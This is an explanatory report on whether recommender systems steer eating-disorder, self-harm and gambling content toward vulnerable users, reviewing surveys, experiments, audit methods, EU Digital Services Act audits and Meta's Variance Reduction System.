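People who want to recover from an eating disorder may look for videos about recovery. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained something likely to reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts, body comparisons or romanticized descriptions of starvation.

Patients who had more recovery videos in their feeds also tended to have more videos promoting eating disorders. Across the 42 patients, the two counts had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they put the patients in exactly the same order. The correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for how much TikTok each person watched. Both counts exclude videos that carried both kinds of hashtag, which made up about a quarter of those the researchers identified.

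A recommender could produce this pattern without any notion of illness or recovery, because the same people watch both kinds of video. Patients may also have searched for both, and some creators mix the hashtags to reach more viewers. The test accounts that Jamie and colleagues ran also received supportive and potentially harmful videos together, so patients' own searches are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

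Patients describe much the same thing. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports interviews with 31 British adults. Those who had gone to TikTok and Instagram for recovery content described being drawn into repeated cycles of weight-loss and beauty posts. Participants in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, a similar interview study, said that watching a single video was enough to bring many more like it, a theme the researchers called "View One, See More". The interviews show that some people received this content while trying to avoid it, but they can't establish what the software did.

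### Self-harm content that pupils did not search for

Such small groups can't show how common the experience is. Bear, Soneson and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, used a survey of pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges in England, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Most answered in February and March 2025. Of the 28,797 who answered the question on self-harm content, 34.5% had come across some online in the past month, and over half of those had seen it only once or twice.

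The survey then asked the exposed pupils how they had come across it, and they could tick several answers:

| How they came across it | Share of exposed pupils |
|---|---|
| It appeared in their feed or as a suggestion while browsing | 66.2% |
| It was embedded in unrelated content | 23.5% |
| Some other way | 15.1% |
| By accident, for example through a misleading link | 12.1% |
| Someone shared it with them | 8.1% |
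| They searched for it | 7.5% |

Most pupils therefore saw no self-harm content that month, and about 23% of all respondents had seen some through a feed. Few of those who saw it had searched for it.

Bear and colleagues describe the feed as algorithm-driven, but pupils could also have answered "It appeared in my feed" about a post from a friend or an account they followed. The survey also asked whether pupils had "come across" the content, which suggests an accident, so some who had searched for it may have answered no. Pupils also had to decide for themselves what counted as self-harm content, so they could have included posts about recovery.

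Lonelier and more depressed pupils were more likely to have seen it without looking for it. After adjusting for age, gender, bullying and other factors, Bear and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation in a pupil's depression score was associated with 1.53 times the odds of purely passive exposure, compared with no exposure, and 2.30 times the odds of exposure only through searching.

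Depressed pupils may simply spend more time online and so see more of every kind of content. The survey didn't measure screen time, but pupils who had received threatening or aggressive messages had 1.92 times the odds of passive exposure to self-harm content. Long hours online could easily produce that link, but it's not obvious that a recommender that had learned to detect depression would.

Girls were also much more likely than boys to have seen self-harm content in the past month (42% versus 24% in the raw figures).

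Britain's new rules on protecting children online came into force in the summer of 2025. The campaign group Molly Rose Foundation (2026) surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 shortly before the change and again in April and May 2026. Both times, over a third reported seeing high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders.

### Three routes to the same feed

In all of these records, people who are unwell or who feel worse see more of the content that could harm them. This association could arise in at least three ways.

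| Route | What happens | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Vulnerable people search for the content or follow accounts that post it | Logs of how each post reached the user, together with earlier searches and follows |
| Lingering | They pause on posts they did not ask for, and the feed supplies more | Watch times and what the feed showed next; ideally, a trial in which the ranking ignores watch time for randomly chosen users |
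| Worsening | The content makes people feel worse, including some who were well before | Repeated measures of symptoms; ideally, a trial that reduces the content for randomly chosen users |

Only lingering is emergent targeting in the full sense, because the system increases exposure in response to a signal the person didn't mean to give. Seeking can start the same process, though, if a single search leads to weeks of recommendations. Worsening would create a vulnerability instead of finding one. An association can also arise without any of the three. For example, if girls dislike their bodies more often than boys do and also see more fashion posts, body dissatisfaction would be associated with seeing fashion posts even if neither affected the other.

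Records that follow the same people over time can separate some of these possibilities. A common method uses two equations, here in simplified form:

exposure next month = a × exposure now + b × distress now

distress next month = c × distress now + d × exposure now

If b is positive, distress comes before exposure, as it would with seeking or lingering. Telling those two apart requires more detail. If d is positive, exposure comes before distress, as it would with worsening. Both can be positive, in which case distress and exposure reinforce each other.

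The analysis also has to compare each person's figures with that person's own average. Otherwise, people who are always unhappier than others and always see more dieting videos can make both b and d look positive, even if their unhappiness and the videos they see don't affect each other from month to month.

Meta's study and the school survey each measured distress only once, so neither can be used to estimate b or d. The review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain describes two attempts to follow TikTok users over time. Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image, or of body image on TikTok use. Their method compared each girl with her own average, but the sample was far too small to detect modest effects, and the surveys measured how much the girls used TikTok, not what they saw there.

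Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restrictive diets, and both disordered eating and this engagement increased over time. This order is consistent with students seeking out such videos and lingering on them, but the analysis did not separate differences between students from changes within each student.

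#### Seeking and lingering

Few of the exposed pupils in the school survey said they had searched for self-harm content, which suggests that seeking it out is not the main explanation for most of them. Seeking better explains the exposure of pupils who saw the most. Among pupils who had seen self-harm content only by searching, 30% had seen it just once or twice, compared with 59% of those who had seen it only passively. Searches may also lead to later recommendations, which pupils would then report as content that appeared in their feed.

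A search also doesn't always mean that someone wants harmful material. In the 2023 edition of the survey, about two thirds of the pupils who had looked for self-harm content gave reasons that could be positive, such as finding support or meeting others with similar experiences.

There is some evidence that mental health videos are unusually hard to get out of a TikTok feed. In a Washington Post analysis of viewing histories from nearly 900 American users, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), watching a mental health video led to similar videos more readily than watching videos on subjects such as politics, cats or Taylor Swift. The mental health videos were also harder to get rid of afterwards. One user, aged 35, said that scrolling past them didn't seem to help.

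The participants were readers who chose to send in their data, and some may have done so because their feeds already troubled them. The analysis also compared video topics, not healthy and unwell users. Mental health videos could persist in feeds because TikTok reacts more strongly to them, or because people who stop to watch one usually stop to watch the next.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, offer firmer evidence that a brief change in viewing can have a lasting effect on a feed. They studied a major short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

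The campaign had the opposite effect. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% compared with the other group. Engagement remained higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues trace this to the recommender. Before the campaign, it had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had few of their reactions to learn from. The reminders supplied those reactions, and the recommender updated its estimate of these users' interests. After the campaign ended, it kept recommending related celebrity videos.

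Because the groups were assigned at random, we can attribute the difference between them to the campaign. It is less clear how much of the lasting increase came from the recommender and how much from users' new habits, but the mix of videos in their feeds also changed, which new habits alone wouldn't explain as easily.

The experiment covered the platform's users in general, not vulnerable users specifically, and the videos that kept appearing were about celebrities, which many viewers probably enjoyed. The researchers regard the change as a better match between users and content. But if someone pauses on dieting videos during one bad week, the same kind of update could keep dieting videos in their feed for weeks after the mood has passed. This is an inference, though a fairly short one, because the mechanism requires only that the person react to something the feed had rarely shown before.

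#### Worsening

The best evidence for the third route comes from short experiments. In several described in the 2026 review, young women who watched pro-anorexia, appearance-focused or dieting videos were less satisfied with their bodies and had lower self-esteem afterwards. Researchers chose what the women watched, so the order of cause and effect is clear. But the effects were short-term, and according to the review, it is still unclear whether long-term TikTok use makes eating disorders worse.

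The content people watch seems to matter more than the time they spend watching. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, another 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis in which idealised bodies did more harm in TikTok videos than in Instagram photos, and a second that found no significant link between short-video use and body image. Both findings can be true if the harm comes from particular videos that only some users see in large numbers. In that case, studies that record only hours of use will miss most of the harm.

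The evidence on self-harm content is mostly people's own accounts. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey of nearly 5,300 social media users, about 95% of whom had self-harmed. Of those who had, 77% said content they saw online had led them to harm themselves more severely. People can be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most willing to respond.

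About 35% of all respondents said seeing or sharing such content worsened their mood, and 1.5% said it improved their mood. For 53%, the effect depended on how they were feeling at the time. A trial that measured only a post's average effect could therefore find little harm, even if the post was dangerous to people who saw it on a bad day.

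## How emergent targeting could be detected

The main difficulty in detecting emergent targeting is identifying the vulnerable users, since nobody is measuring a vulnerability that hasn't been named. Testing whether a feed shows more self-harm posts to the people they endanger requires knowing who those people are. A platform can see that engagement rose after an update without having any record that connects the rise to people with a gambling or eating disorder.

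Even well-known risks can go unmeasured. The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommender may cause or worsen harm from repeated videos about sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

### Why controlling for clicks can hide the effect

Even if a platform knows which of its users have a gambling disorder, its analysts could miss the targeting, as this example with six invented users shows.

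| User | Gambling disorder | Clicks on betting ads last month | Betting ads shown this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 20 | 40 |
| Ben | Yes | 20 | 40 |
| Chloe | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Dan | No | 20 | 40 |
| Eve | No | 2 | 4 |
| Femi | No | 2 | 4 |

The users with the disorder see 28 betting ads on average, and the others see 16. An analyst might suspect that the gap exists because some people like betting ads more, and so compare only users with the same number of clicks. The gap then disappears. Ana and Ben see as many ads as Dan, and Chloe sees as many as Eve and Femi.

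But suppose Ana and Ben would have clicked only twice without the disorder. They would then have seen four ads each, so the disorder brought each of them 36 more. It did so entirely through their clicks:

disorder → clicks → ads

The system learns about a user's disorder through clicks, which makes clicks a mediator in statistical terms. An analysis that holds clicks constant therefore removes the effect it was meant to find.

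Comparing users with equal clicks can still show whether the system responds to other signs of the disorder, such as late-night sessions. It can't show how much extra exposure the disorder causes. To estimate that, analysts should adjust for factors that come before both the disorder and the clicks, such as age and gender, but not for the clicks themselves.

Holding clicks constant can also mislead in the other direction. Dan clicks often but doesn't have the disorder, so he probably has another reason to click, such as a love of football. If the system also sends betting ads to people who watch football, Dan will see more betting ads than Ana even though they click equally often, and the disorder will seem to reduce the number she sees.

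### Tests a platform could run

#### Linking exposure to health or self-exclusion records

The most direct test would link the ads people saw, with their consent, to their medical records or to registers of people who have barred themselves from gambling. A gap between people with and without a given disorder would show unequal exposure, but interest matching could also explain it.

The platform could test for exploitation with a lift test, withholding a betting campaign from randomly chosen users. If the campaign raised average monthly losses by $2 among recreational bettors and by $90 among people with a gambling disorder, and the platform earned more from the second group, that would be strong evidence of exploitation. If people with the disorder lost just as much without the ads, the system would be matching ads to an interest they were already acting on.

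#### Comparing two feeds within each group

A platform could also randomly give some users a feed that ignores their past behaviour, then calculate how much the personalised ranking adds to the gap between groups:

added gap = (personalised − non-personalised, vulnerable users) − (personalised − non-personalised, other users)

In a made-up example, dieting videos make up 8% of the personalised feed and 3% of the non-personalised feed for people with eating disorders. For everyone else, the figures are 2% and 1.5%. Personalised ranking therefore adds 5 percentage points for the first group and 0.5 for the second, which widens the gap between them by 4.5 points. The other 1.5 points of the gap are already present in the non-personalised feed, and could come from the accounts people chose to follow if that feed shows their posts.

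Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) write in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that randomised experiments run by platforms provide the strongest evidence of what an algorithm does, but are rare and depend on the platform's discretion. X and Meta have both run experiments that changed people's exposure to algorithmic ranking.

If the gap between vulnerable users and others is wider on the personalised feed than on a non-personalised one, the ranking causes some of that gap. If people with eating disorders spent less time on the non-personalised feed and had milder symptoms some weeks later, that would suggest exploitation. If their symptoms were the same on both feeds, interest matching would be the better explanation. Asking users which feed they prefer wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a compulsive gambler might well prefer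 the feed with betting ads.

#### Removing the trait from the embedding

A probe can show that an embedding contains information about a vulnerability, but not that the ranker uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes testing for use by removing the information and checking whether the model's output changes.

Take the simple recommender that stores two numbers for each user and each video. Suppose that a user has the numbers 0.9 and 0.4, and that the first number is high among people with a gambling disorder. A betting video has the numbers 0.5 and 0.2. Replacing the user's 0.9 with the average user's 0.2 changes the predicted interest:

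before: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.53

after: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18

A cooking video with the numbers 0 and 0.7 scores 0.28 both times. It ranks below the betting video before the change and above it afterwards, so the ranking depended on the first number.

In a real embedding, removing a trait can damage other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore recommends control tests, which were run on language models. One control compares targeted removal with removing random information. With an older removal method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of three cases, so the damage couldn't be attributed to the trait. Two newer methods avoided this problem. Another control puts the correct information back and checks that performance recovers.

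*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the method also assumes a probe can detect the trait and engineers can remove it cleanly. Both assumptions are doubtful for a rare disorder that overlaps with an ordinary liking for betting. Researchers have removed user attributes from recommender embeddings, and the *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) on one such method checks the removal by training classifiers to recover the attribute. To detect targeting, researchers would also have to record which ads moved up or down in the ranking after the removal, and for which users.

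The most useful probe would distinguish people with a gambling disorder from people who bet equally often without one. If removing the difference it found caused betting ads to rank lower for people with the disorder, the system would be responding to more than their interest in betting. Outcome data would still be needed to show that this harmed them. If only removing the general liking for betting had an effect, the result would suggest interest matching. It wouldn't rule out vulnerability targeting, however, because the probe compares people with equal engagement and so misses any effect the disorder has through engagement.

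#### Finding out whose engagement rose

The last test checks whether a few users account for most of a gain in engagement, so nobody has to name the vulnerability in advance. Suppose 100,000 users spend an average of 50 minutes a day on an app, and a new ranker raises this by 2%, adding 100,000 minutes a day across all users. If 1,000 users each spend an extra hour a day, they account for 60% of the gain, and everyone else spends an average of about 24 seconds longer. The platform's usual report would show only the 2% increase.

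In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a system that optimizes for longer sessions gains most from people who are already easy to hook, so a concentrated gain is plausible. The platform would have to choose the 1,000 users using records from before the experiment, such as past heavy use or survey answers about regretted time. If it picked the users whose time rose most during the experiment, it would always find a concentrated gain, because some people's use rises by chance.

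An engagement gain under the new ranker would suggest exploitation if it came mainly from people who had said they were trying to cut down, and if they regretted more of their time than similar users did under the old ranker. If engagement rose just as much among heavy users but their regret didn't, interest matching would explain the gain. A platform that found a regretful group could examine what its members had in common and what they had been watching, and might find a vulnerability that nobody had thought to look for.

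### How many users a test needs

Rare conditions require large samples. Suppose 20% of users without a gambling disorder see at least ten betting ads a week. A platform wants an 80% chance of detecting a higher figure among people with the disorder, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people with the disorder it needs is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)/k] / (p₁ − p₀)²

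Here p₁ is the share of people with the disorder who see that many ads, p₀ is the share of people without it who do, and k is the number of people without the disorder for each person with it. If 1% of users have the disorder, k is 99 in a random sample.

| Sample | To detect 30% against 20% | To detect 22% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all users | 16,600 people, 166 with the disorder | 340,000 people, 3,400 with the disorder |
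| Equal groups recruited by diagnosis | 580 people, 290 with the disorder | 13,000 people, 6,500 with the disorder |

Large platforms could easily analyse records for 340,000 people, but getting diagnoses for that many would be much harder. A short questionnaire is a poor substitute. If it correctly classified 90% of people with the disorder and 90% of people without it, only about 8% of those it flagged would have the disorder. The ten-point gap would shrink to less than one point, and the random sample would need about 200,000 people instead of 16,600.

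Detecting a gap of the same size takes roughly four times as many people when the platform compares two feeds within each group, because it has to split each group and compare the two differences.

### What outsiders can do

#### Searching for routes to harmful content

In most test-account audits, researchers decide in advance what each account will do. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed a reinforcement learning agent that finds out for itself which actions lead to a chosen kind of content. For each video, a classifier gives one score between 0 and 1 for how closely the video matches the topic and another for how negative it is. The agent then receives a reward:

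reward = 1 − distance from the goal / √2

If the goal is very negative content about eating disorders, with both scores at 1, a video that scores 0.6 and 0.8 earns a reward of about 0.68. Over thousands of videos, the agent would learn whether liking, watching, reposting or skipping brings it closest to the goal. The sequence of actions would show how easily a user could reach the same content.

The full agent was too slow to run on TikTok, which also blocked accounts it suspected were bots or heavy users. Le and colleagues instead used a fixed rule that liked matching videos and skipped the rest. It continued for at least 100 videos and until it had liked four of the last ten, then scrolled through 50 more without liking any. The eight experiments therefore tested whether a feed can be steered, but did not test whether an agent can learn the best way to steer it.

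After an account stopped liking sad mental health videos, its feed contained twice as many of them as an unpersonalised feed, and three times as many by the end of the experiment. Pet videos also reached three times the comparison level. Liking sad videos regardless of subject made no visible difference, and Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok responds to topics more than to mood. Each experiment used only one account, so the results are tentative, but they show no sign that the feed favoured distressing videos in particular.

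The classifier also worked poorly on posts with some eating disorder and self-harm hashtags, often labelling them as mental health content instead. Someone still has to tell the agent what to look for, so it can find an unexpected route to a known harm but not a harm that nobody has thought of.

#### Grouping ads without preset categories

In *From Pink Tax to Blue Gambling*, Raynal, Stadler and Troncoso tried to avoid choosing the harm in advance. They replayed the web browsing of 36 German users and collected the Google ads that each simulated profile then received on five websites. An algorithm sorted the 704 ads into ten groups by similarity. The researchers discarded groups with no clear pattern, labelled the rest, and checked whether any group went mainly to one kind of user.

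Men's profiles received about 77% of the casino and betting ads. With so few users, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Only 4 of the 16 profiles that received gambling ads had visited gambling websites, and Raynal and colleagues conclude that most of the exposure came from something the ad system had inferred. That may be right, but one of the five sites, kicker.de, covers football and could show betting ads regardless of who was visiting.

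The method still required preset categories for people. The browsing data included only age and gender, so the researchers couldn't check whether any group of ads went mainly to people with debts or an addiction. A larger study could also group users by their behaviour, but with 20 groups of ads and 20 groups of users, about 20 of the 400 combinations would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The researchers would therefore have to retest any suspicious pattern on new data.

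#### Keeping behaviour fixed

Morosini and colleagues used AI agents to separate a platform's response to a user's profile from its response to the user's behaviour. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election, with 80 accounts for each of 14 personas. A language model decided how each persona would react to each post. Some of a persona's accounts gave X a different age, gender or location, but the persona's way of reacting stayed the same.

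Averaged over all personas, the changes made little difference to the content. Within single personas, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. An audit that reports only averages could therefore miss targeting that affects one kind of user. But chance would account for about half of the significant effects, so a result for any one persona needs to be replicated.

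This design would miss much of a gambling disorder's effect on what a person is shown, because the disorder is visible to a platform mostly in the person's behaviour and seldom in a profile. If two accounts behave identically, the test can't detect exposure that results from how someone with the disorder clicks and pauses.

#### Auditing with the platform's help

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose giving auditors limited access to the platform's relevance scores, its predictions of how likely each user is to engage with a post or ad. The audit would have four steps:

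1. The auditor recruits volunteers whose traits are known and uploads an ad with a separate list of accounts for each group.
2. The platform calculates how relevant the ad is to each volunteer.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts and returns them.
4. The auditor tests whether the groups' scores differ.

An auditor could upload a betting ad with one list of people who have a gambling disorder and another of people who don't. Competing bids were a problem even in the paired-ad experiments, but here they can't cause a difference between the groups because no auction takes place.

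The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person hardly changes the probability of any result:

P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person), and the same with the two swapped

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. When ε is 1, the noise changes each count by about one person on average. For a test of fairness in job ads, Imana and colleagues calculate that the noise typically makes the required sample about four times as large, and at most 6.34 times. If a factor of four also applied to the gambling example, the test would need about 2,300 recruits instead of 580.

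Each additional question reduces the volunteers' privacy. If an auditor divided the same total privacy allowance among 100 ads, the noise in each count would average about 100 people. The method is therefore much better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching for a vulnerability that nobody has named.

Controlling for engagement is a problem here too. In a test of job ads, the auditor compares only men and women who are qualified for the job, because qualifications are a legitimate reason for a higher score. A platform could argue that interest in betting is an equally legitimate reason, and demand that the auditor compare only people who are equally interested. That comparison would hide any effect of gambling disorder on interest in betting.

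Nobody had implemented the system when it was proposed, and it relies on the platform to run its real algorithm and report the scores honestly. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties would discourage cheating and cite the cost to Volkswagen of violating emissions rules. But that case also shows that a large company may cheat on an official test despite the threat of penalties.

### What official audits have checked

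Auditors hired under the European Union's Digital Services Act should have much better access to platform data than outside researchers do. The act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors all relevant data. It also forbids platforms from targeting ads by profiling users with sensitive data, including health data.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors checked that ban in the first reports on four platforms, published in late 2024.

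| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor relied on |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Advertisers can choose only from approved targeting options, which exclude sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | A contract makes the party controlling a campaign's data responsible for that data |
| TikTok | KPMG | The moderation system blocks ads that contain banned keywords |

A betting company could pass all three checks by choosing no sensitive option, signing the contract and avoiding the banned words. The delivery system could still learn from reported deposits to show the company's ads to compulsive gamblers. As Solarova and colleagues point out, none of the checks can reveal whether a system reaches the same people through patterns in their behaviour.

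Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential parts may describe more testing. But *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. For YouTube, EY compared the recommender's documentation and code with the company's public list of its main parameters. Such a check can confirm that watch time is an input without showing what the system has learned from it.

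KPMG also gave no opinion on whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its service, because the Commission was already investigating. The Commission's preliminary findings of November 2026 concern the same two duties. Such gaps leave the most contested systems with the least scrutiny, and Holznagel sees no legal basis for them.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions on matters under investigation, some of them negative. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk and then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation.

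Across the large platforms, the share of positive audit opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The figures come from KPMG, one of the auditors. The change may reflect better compliance, but replacing a critical auditor can also reduce the number of negative opinions. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* notes that platforms and auditors chose their own definitions and methods, which makes the results on recommenders hard to compare.

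The third round was coming out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Some auditors do reject a platform's reasoning. FTI found for the second year running that Pornhub failed to comply with its duty to protect minors. But that dispute was about age checks, which are far easier to inspect than what a recommender has learned.

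### The privacy objection

Many of these tests need health data that privacy advocates don't want platforms to have. A list of users with a gambling disorder could leak, or a company could use it to sell more betting ads. EU law requires explicit consent for ad profiling based on health data, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025).

A few hundred or a few thousand volunteers may be enough to detect emergent targeting, so a platform doesn't need a diagnosis for every user. Independent researchers can hold the volunteers' medical information. In the TikTok studies of people with eating disorders, participants gave researchers their viewing records, so nobody had to send the platform a diagnosis. Researchers can measure exposure well this way, but they can't see the recommender scores that led to it.

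Differential privacy is another way to address privacy concerns, and Imana and colleagues had already recommended it in their audit of job ads. They wanted platforms to use it instead of improvised privacy rules, such as LinkedIn's practice of hiding counties with very few viewers, because researchers can calculate exactly how much the noise it adds affects their results.

But in a platform-supported audit, the noise protects volunteers from the auditor, who may already know their diagnoses. The platform receives a separate list of accounts for each group. Even if the lists are unlabeled, the platform could probably guess how the groups differ when the lists arrive with a betting ad. Imana and colleagues' proposal does not cover privacy risks from the platform, so an audit of health conditions would need further protection, such as a law against the platform keeping the lists.

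The 2020 paper *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* proposes an audit that needs no access to users or their personal data. The auditor tests whether the platform's filtering follows a rule about how it may treat inputs that differ in a specified way. For instance, a regulator might require similar feeds for two invented histories that differ only in late-night use. The audit protects privacy well, but someone must already know that late-night use matters, and finding that out may still require data from people who have the disorder.

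An ad system can act on any health information in its embeddings even if the company refuses to collect health data. Without health labels for at least a sample of users, the company and its auditors have little chance of noticing this.

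## Engineering limits and what they cost

### Removing sensitive inputs

The obvious way to keep a system from misusing a sensitive trait is to delete the trait from its inputs. Facebook tried this with its lookalike audience tool, which finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list. In 2019, to settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, the company agreed to offer a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. It ignored users' age, gender, postcode, religious views, political views and three other profile fields.

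Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of 10,000 voters. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw an ad through the ordinary tool and 91.2% through the tool that ignored gender. With either tool, a list from a single age group also produced an audience of much the same age.

To measure racial skew, the researchers estimated how much each audience overlapped with large lists of Black and white voters. When the tools started from Black voters, the modified tool's audience included about 62% of the Black list and 12% of the white list, compared with 61% and 16% for the ordinary tool. The modified tool separated the two groups slightly more sharply in that comparison, but over repeated samples its skew was slightly smaller than the ordinary tool's.

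Sapiezynski and colleagues don't think Facebook made a mistake. The modified tool still compared people's online activity, which differs enough between men and women, or young and old, to stand in for the deleted fields. Even if Facebook deleted every interest label that mentions gambling, the betting company in the earlier example could upload a list of its biggest depositors, and the tool could still find people who visit the same websites at the same hours as those depositors.

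Changing how an audience is built also doesn't change how the platform delivers ads within it. In one Special Ad audience that was roughly balanced by gender, 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. According to the Justice Department, Meta stopped using the Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the US government.

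### Scrubbing a trait from an embedding

Engineers can go further and try to remove the information about a trait from the embedding itself. One method, adversarial training, trains the recommender alongside a probe that tries to guess the trait:

training loss = recommendation error − λ × probe error

Training lowers this loss, so it favors embeddings from which the probe predicts the trait poorly. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the trait and less on accurate recommendations. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* reports that this method hid much of the information about users' gender in film and music data, with a small drop in recommendation accuracy.

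A probe for gambling disorder would need examples of people whose diagnosis the platform knows. Using the probe would also remove only the information it detects, so a stronger probe might later recover the trait.

The loss of accuracy could be larger too, because a gambling disorder affects the clicks the system predicts. In the earlier made-up example, 2% of users gamble compulsively and click on 20% of betting ads, everyone else clicks on 2% of them, and all users click on 5% of shoe ads. A system that can tell the groups apart shows betting ads to the compulsive gamblers and shoe ads to everyone else, and gets 5.3 clicks per 100 ads. If engineers remove every difference the system can detect between the groups, it predicts a 2.36% click rate on betting ads for everyone, so it shows all users shoe ads and gets 5 clicks per 100.

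The platform loses about 6% of its clicks, all of them from compulsive gamblers. If the population included sports fans who bet without harm but whose behaviour looked similar, the same change would take betting ads away from those fans too.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

A platform can instead leave the inputs unchanged and correct the outcome. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) under the 2022 settlement to make the audience for each housing ad resemble the people eligible to see it. It later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit ads.

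VRS compares two ratios for each group. For women, they are:

eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to eligible women / impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users, over the past 30 days

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to women / all impressions of this ad

An impression is one showing of an ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

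Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the ad's delivery to match the eligible audience.

To move them, VRS adds a multiplier to the auction formula:

total value = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score

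Suppose an ad for a rental flat has a bid and action rate that multiply to 2 cents, and a quality score worth 1 cent. Its total is 3 cents, so it loses to a rival ad worth 4 cents. If a multiplier of 2 is applied to the 2 cents, the total rises to 5 cents and the ad wins.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's software chooses the multiplier. A learned controller uses the user's embedding and the direction of the ad's current imbalance, such as too few women, to determine whether to adjust the bid. The upward multiplier is large enough to lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. In the version that also adjusts downward, the lower multiplier sends the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. Gender and race have separate controllers. The software combines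 their outputs by vote and leaves the bid unchanged if there is a tie.

The controller never receives a user's gender or race, and Meta leaves both out of the data used to build the embedding. The controller could steer ads towards women only if the embedding still contained clues to gender, so VRS seems to depend on the same kind of proxies that made Special Ad Audiences fail. Meta needs group totals to measure the imbalance. It uses the gender that people report and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, adding random noise to protect privacy.

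In a two-week live test, the version that adjusts in both directions reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The settlement then set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

| Trait | Size of ad | Variance of 5% or less | Variance of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | At least 300 impressions | 78.3% of ads | 90.2% of ads |
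| Gender | At least 1,000 impressions | 84.5% of ads | 91.7% of ads |
| Race (estimated) | At least 300 impressions | 56.8% of ads | 80.1% of ads |
| Race (estimated) | At least 1,000 impressions | 61.0% of ads | 81.0% of ads |

An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, recalculated the variance from figures that Meta supplied. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

### Fewer people reached, at a higher price

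In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running each ad twice. They labelled one copy as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and left the other unlabelled. The ads were for things other than housing, such as golf, a hair product and universities, because Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label.

VRS did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% for 15 of 18 ads without VRS.

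But across all 36 pairs, the VRS copies reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. For the hair product ad, which Meta's system would otherwise show disproportionately to Black women, both groups saw the ad less in four of six comparisons. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because it narrows the gap without helping the group that was missing out. Each ad's two copies went to different random audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, so differences in competition from other ads may have affected individual pairs.

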